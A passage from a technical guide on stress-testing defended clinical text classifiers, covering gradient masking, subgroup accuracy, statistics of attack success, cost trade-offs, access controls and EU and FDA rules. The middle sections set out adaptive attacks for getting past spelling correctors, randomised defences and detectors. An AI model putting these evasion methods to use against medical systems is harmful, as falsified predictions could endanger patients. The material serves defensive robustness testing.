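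Checking the stored file also cannot detect faults that an attacker induces in memory after the server has loaded it. *Hammering the Diagnosis* (Saber Latibari, Nazari and colleagues, 2025) simulated this threat by flipping 20 bits in the weights of a vision transformer that classifies skin lesions.

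## Testing the defended classifier before use

A developer who has chosen a defence and checked the weights should test the complete system once more, in this order:

1. Freeze the model and everything around it that affects a prediction.
2. Recheck accuracy on clean records, separately for each group of patients.
3. Repeat the attacks that the original model faced.
4. Run new attacks designed around the defence.

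Before testing, the developer should freeze the weights, the tokeniser, any spelling corrector or synonym list, the decision thresholds and the number of random copies in a vote. She should record a hash of each file so she can later prove which version passed. The test records should come from patients whose notes were not used in training or tuning. If she changes anything after seeing the results, she needs new records, because she has now fitted the system to the old ones.

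A defence can leave overall accuracy almost unchanged and still harm one group. Suppose a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 clean records correctly, including 88 of the 100 from patients with rare diseases. After the developer adds a spelling corrector, the total drops to 890, a fall of one percentage point. If the corrector caused all ten new errors by garbling the names of rare diseases, accuracy in that group fell from 88 to 78 per cent. It is also worth comparing accuracy before and after the defence is added by age, sex, ethnicity, hospital and length of note.

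Testers need to rerun the original attacks on the defended model, since stored edits that worked against one model often fail against another. Wang and Lin recommend attacking the entire test set instead of a small sample. They also note that the *TextAttack* library offered only attacks developed before 2021, so a model that resists its standard set may never have been tested against newer methods.

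### Gradient masking

Gradient masking makes the gradients useless to an attacker while the model stays vulnerable. In the two-number example, the token at (0.4, −0.2) scored 0.5, and FGSM changed the label by moving the token to (0.0, 0.2). If a defence multiplies every score by 100, the original token scores 50, which a sigmoid turns into a probability about 2 × 10⁻²² below 1. 32-bit arithmetic rounds that probability to exactly 1, so the loss and its gradient are both zero.

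FGSM and PGD then leave the vector unchanged, and the tester records a failed attack. But the model is as easy to fool as before, because (0.0, 0.2) now scores −10, which still means "low risk". If the tester divides the scores by 100 before computing the loss, the gradient is nonzero again and both attacks work.

Word-editing attacks can stall for the same reason. If the classifier's confidence is 1.00 with or without the word "rash", TextFooler can't determine which word to change first. This is the "illusion of robustness" that Wang and Lin discuss.

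The standard work on the problem is *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018). Its warning signs include these:

- A one-step attack succeeds more often than a many-step attack. PGD can reach every point that FGSM can, so it should do at least as well.
- A black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box attack, although anyone with the weights can run the black-box attack too.
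- Random changes fool the model in a region where the gradient attack found nothing.
- An attack with no limit on ε succeeds less than 100 per cent of the time. Without a limit, the attacker could replace all of a record's vectors with those of a patient who has a different label.

The comparison between black-box and white-box attacks is less reliable for text. In Moradi and Samwald's tests on undefended models, TextBugger's misspellings did slightly more damage in the black-box version, so a gap of one or two points needn't mean masking. A large gap that appears only after the developer adds the defence is a much stronger sign of it.

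### Attacks adapted to the defence

An adaptive attack assumes that the attacker knows how the defence works. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences for image classifiers from a leading 2018 conference and found that seven relied on masked gradients. They broke six of those completely and one partly. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes attacks that got past 13 more defences, even though the developers had tried to test them against adaptive attacks. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate these tests, because each defence needs an attack tuned to it.

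Both papers are about images, but their approach carries over to the defences for text:

| Defence | Why the original attack may fail | How to adapt the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | The model trained on the same attack | Use another synonym list, more steps and new starting points |
| Spelling correction | The corrector undoes most typos and has no gradient | Look for typos that it turns into the wrong word |
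| PuRe, random mixtures or masking | Scores vary from run to run | Average the scores or gradients over many runs |
| Temperature scaling | Confidence scores mislead the search | Rescale the scores, or use them before the softmax |
| Detector | It flags records near the decision boundary | Fool the classifier and detector together |
| Certified synonym list | The proof covers every listed swap | Use words outside the list |

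Athalye and colleagues devised a way to attack image filters that have no useful gradient, and it should also work on a spelling corrector. The attack runs the text through the corrector as usual, then computes the gradient as if the corrector had changed nothing. This gradient is approximate, but it is often good enough to guide the search.

Against a detector, the tester can search for an edited record x′ that maximises

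L(x′, y) − λ · D(x′)

where D is the detector's suspicion score and λ sets its weight. The attack succeeds only if the classifier gives the wrong label and the detector raises no alarm. A simpler test, which suits SIFD, is to keep editing until the classifier is confident in the wrong label.

An adapted attack can also fail because of a bug. The tester should first run it with the defence switched off and check that it does about as well as the original attack. If it doesn't, its failure against the defended model isn't evidence that the defence works.

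### How many records to attack

Suppose the tester attacks 200 records that the classifier originally labelled correctly, and 20 flip. The success rate is 10 per cent, but a different 200 records would probably give a slightly different figure. The Wilson interval, a standard formula for proportions, is

[ p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / ( 1 + z²/n )

If the classifier's predictions flip for 20 of 200 records, the flip rate is 10 per cent, with a 95 per cent Wilson interval of about 7 to 15 per cent. If they flip for 4 records in a group of 40 patients, the rate is the same but the interval is 4 to 23 per cent. A test set that is large enough overall may therefore be far too small to estimate the flip rate for the groups within it.

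Suppose none of 300 records flips. If the true flip rate were r, the chance of this result would be (1 − r)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5 per cent when r is about 1 per cent. The tester can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the flip rate is below about 1 per cent. Dividing 3 by the number of records gives nearly the same bound. The bound holds only for the attacks she tried, and a new attack might flip all 300 records.

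These calculations assume that the records are independent. If the 300 notes come from 100 patients and each patient's notes tend to flip together, the test may be little more informative than one on 100 independent records, for which the upper bound is 3 per cent. Testing one note per patient avoids this problem.

A tester who runs several attacks should count a record as flipped if any of them succeeds. For example, suppose two attacks each flip 20 of the 200 records, and 8 of those records are the same. Together the attacks flip 32 different records, a rate of 16 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for either attack alone.

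A tester who wants to show that the rate is below 5 per cent needs 59 records if none flips, 93 if one flips and 124 if two flip. She has to choose the number of records in advance, because the stated confidence no longer holds if she keeps adding records until the result looks acceptable.

To compare two models, a tester needs the results for each record as well as the totals. Suppose that, among 200 records both models label correctly, the attack flips 30 in the original model and 20 in the defended one. If 12 flip only in the original and 2 only in the defended model, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 1 per cent of the time. If the numbers are 25 and 15, the figure is about 15 per cent. The totals are the same in both cases, but only the first case is good evidence that the defence helped.

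### Deciding whether to accept the defended model

Suppose a hospital wants to flag patients whose condition may soon get worse, and 100 of every 1,000 patients are at high risk. It assigns a penalty of 20 units to each missed high-risk patient and 1 unit to each false alarm. All the figures in this example are illustrative.

| Model and records | Missed patients | False alarms | Cost per 1,000 patients |
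|---|---|---|---|
| Original, clean | 10 | 90 | 290 |
| Defended, clean | 12 | 130 | 370 |
| Original, attacked | 60 | 200 | 1,400 |
| Defended, attacked | 25 | 180 | 680 |

If attackers alter a share a of the records, chosen at random, the expected costs are

- original model: 290 + 1,110 × a
- defended model: 370 + 310 × a

The two costs are equal at a = 0.10, so the defended model is the better choice only if attackers alter more than one record in ten. If the hospital expects them to alter one in a hundred, the original model costs about 301 units and the defended one about 373. Raising the cost of a missed patient from 20 to 100 units lowers the break-even point only from 10 to about 6 per cent.

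But attackers seldom choose records at random. Someone who wants to hide illness would alter only the records of high-risk patients. The break-even point is then about 11 per cent of those patients, or 1.1 per cent of all records. If attackers alter 1 per cent of all records, all from high-risk patients, the total loss is 390 units for the original model and 396 for the defended one. That difference is too small to show which model is better, given the uncertainty in the estimates. For instance, if a model misses 25 of 100 high-risk patients, the 95 per cent interval for its miss rate is about 18 to 34 per cent.

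Based on these figures, the hospital should not yet switch every patient to the defended model. It could try to reduce the false alarms on clean records, or use the defended model only where someone has a motive to conceal a high risk. It might also set a maximum miss rate under attack and reject any model that exceeds it, however well that model performs otherwise. Clinicians and patients should help decide how many false alarms are acceptable to avoid missing one patient, because developers have no special knowledge of this.

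### Controls outside the model

Every user of the classifier should have to log in. vLLM's API key doesn't protect the classification endpoint, so the endpoint needs separate access control. A login won't stop a dishonest clinician, but it links each query to a person.

A limit on repeated queries slows attacks that search by trial and error. If the service accepts 20 versions of a record per day, BERT-Attack's average of 454 queries on film reviews would take 23 days, and TextFooler's 1,134 would take 57. Guo and colleagues' attack, which prepares its edits on another model, would take six days. The limit should apply to the patient's record as well as the account, so that an attacker can't avoid it by borrowing a colleague's login. An attacker who submits only two or three well-prepared edits will still stay under any limit that staff could work with.

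The service can also return less information. Chang and colleagues warn that an attacker who sees a model's explanations can use them to make other attacks more effective, and confidence scores help attackers in the same way. But a clinician may need the explanation and the score to recognise a bad prediction. One compromise is to show both to the treating clinician and only the label to billing staff.

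The log should contain each version of the text, the user, the time, the model version and the output. An investigator can then look for a run of nearly identical notes that stops soon after the label changes. Honest corrections can produce a similar pattern, so it is grounds for a review but doesn't prove fraud. The log also contains patient data, so it needs the same protection as the patient records.

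Clinicians can't review every prediction, but they can check a random sample and every case where a small edit reverses an important decision. The reviewer needs to see the earlier version of the note. If she sees only the final version, she may be no more likely than the classifier to detect a false but plausible edit.

Earlier test results may not hold once the classifier has new weights, a different threshold, a longer synonym list or an updated tokeniser, so each of these changes requires a retest. Reusing some of the old test records allows testers to compare versions, and adding new ones shows whether the model still works on the notes staff are writing now.

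### What regulators ask in December 2026

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. The European Commission's *Article 15* page lists adversarial examples, poisoned training data and poisoned pre-trained components among the threats that providers must address "where appropriate". Providers must also declare the system's accuracy in its instructions for use. The article sets no maximum attack success rate.

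The EU Artificial Intelligence Act requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties" who exploit a system's vulnerabilities. It is unclear whether a doctor with permission to write in the record counts as one, but her misleading note may still be an adversarial example. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte and colleagues identify shortcomings in these provisions and hope to inform the standards that will support them. Providers should test the classifier against edits by insiders however lawyers interpret the wording.

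These duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include emergency patient triage. For AI in products under Annex I, including medical devices, they will apply from 2 August 2028. The law firm Taylor Wessing expects most AI-enabled medical devices to count as high-risk, because most need an outside body to assess them. A classifier that only assigns billing codes may fall outside both groups.

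A device on the EU market before the relevant date can stay there without meeting the new duties unless its design changes significantly. The regulation's recital on this point gives no examples of a significant change. A provider who plans to retrain a model on attacked records after that date should therefore first find out whether retraining would end the exemption.

The rules for medical devices could still change. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where device law already provides equivalent protection, and it may then limit duties under the AI Act, including those in Article 15. A separate reform proposed in December 2025 would make device law the main framework for medical AI, according to Taylor Wessing. In late November 2026, Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported that the European Parliament would vote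 on the reform in December.

Technical standards are late too. As of October 2026, the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025) lists only one finished standard for high-risk systems, which covers quality management. The rest are still in development, so providers have no official European method for measuring a classifier's resistance to attack. Compliance with the Cyber Resilience Act can count towards the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act, but the Cyber Resilience Act excludes products covered by the EU's medical device regulations.

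In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device, a category that generally excludes billing software. Federal law requires makers of internet-capable devices to submit a list of software components and a plan for finding and fixing security vulnerabilities. The FDA's cybersecurity guidance, finalised in June 2025, explains what evidence to supply.

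The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, a January 2025 draft, is more specific to AI and lists model evasion and data poisoning among the threats to consider. Its recommendations are non-binding. An FDA agenda put the final version on the B-list, the lower of two priority levels. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported in October that AI was again among the agency's guidance priorities, this time for fiscal 2027.

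The FDA also lets a manufacturer seek approval in advance for planned model updates, through a predetermined change control plan. King & Spalding's *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance* dates the first final guidance to December 2024, and Yoo (2025) reports that the agency issued another final version on 18 August 2025. A developer who expects to retrain a classifier against new attacks could put the retraining method, the attack tests and the pass marks in such a plan.

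*Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) updated in March 2025, groups attacks on models that predict labels into evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks. It describes attackers by their goals, capabilities and knowledge. These terms are useful in a test report because other testers will understand them. The taxonomy is voluntary and contains no pass mark for a clinical classifier.
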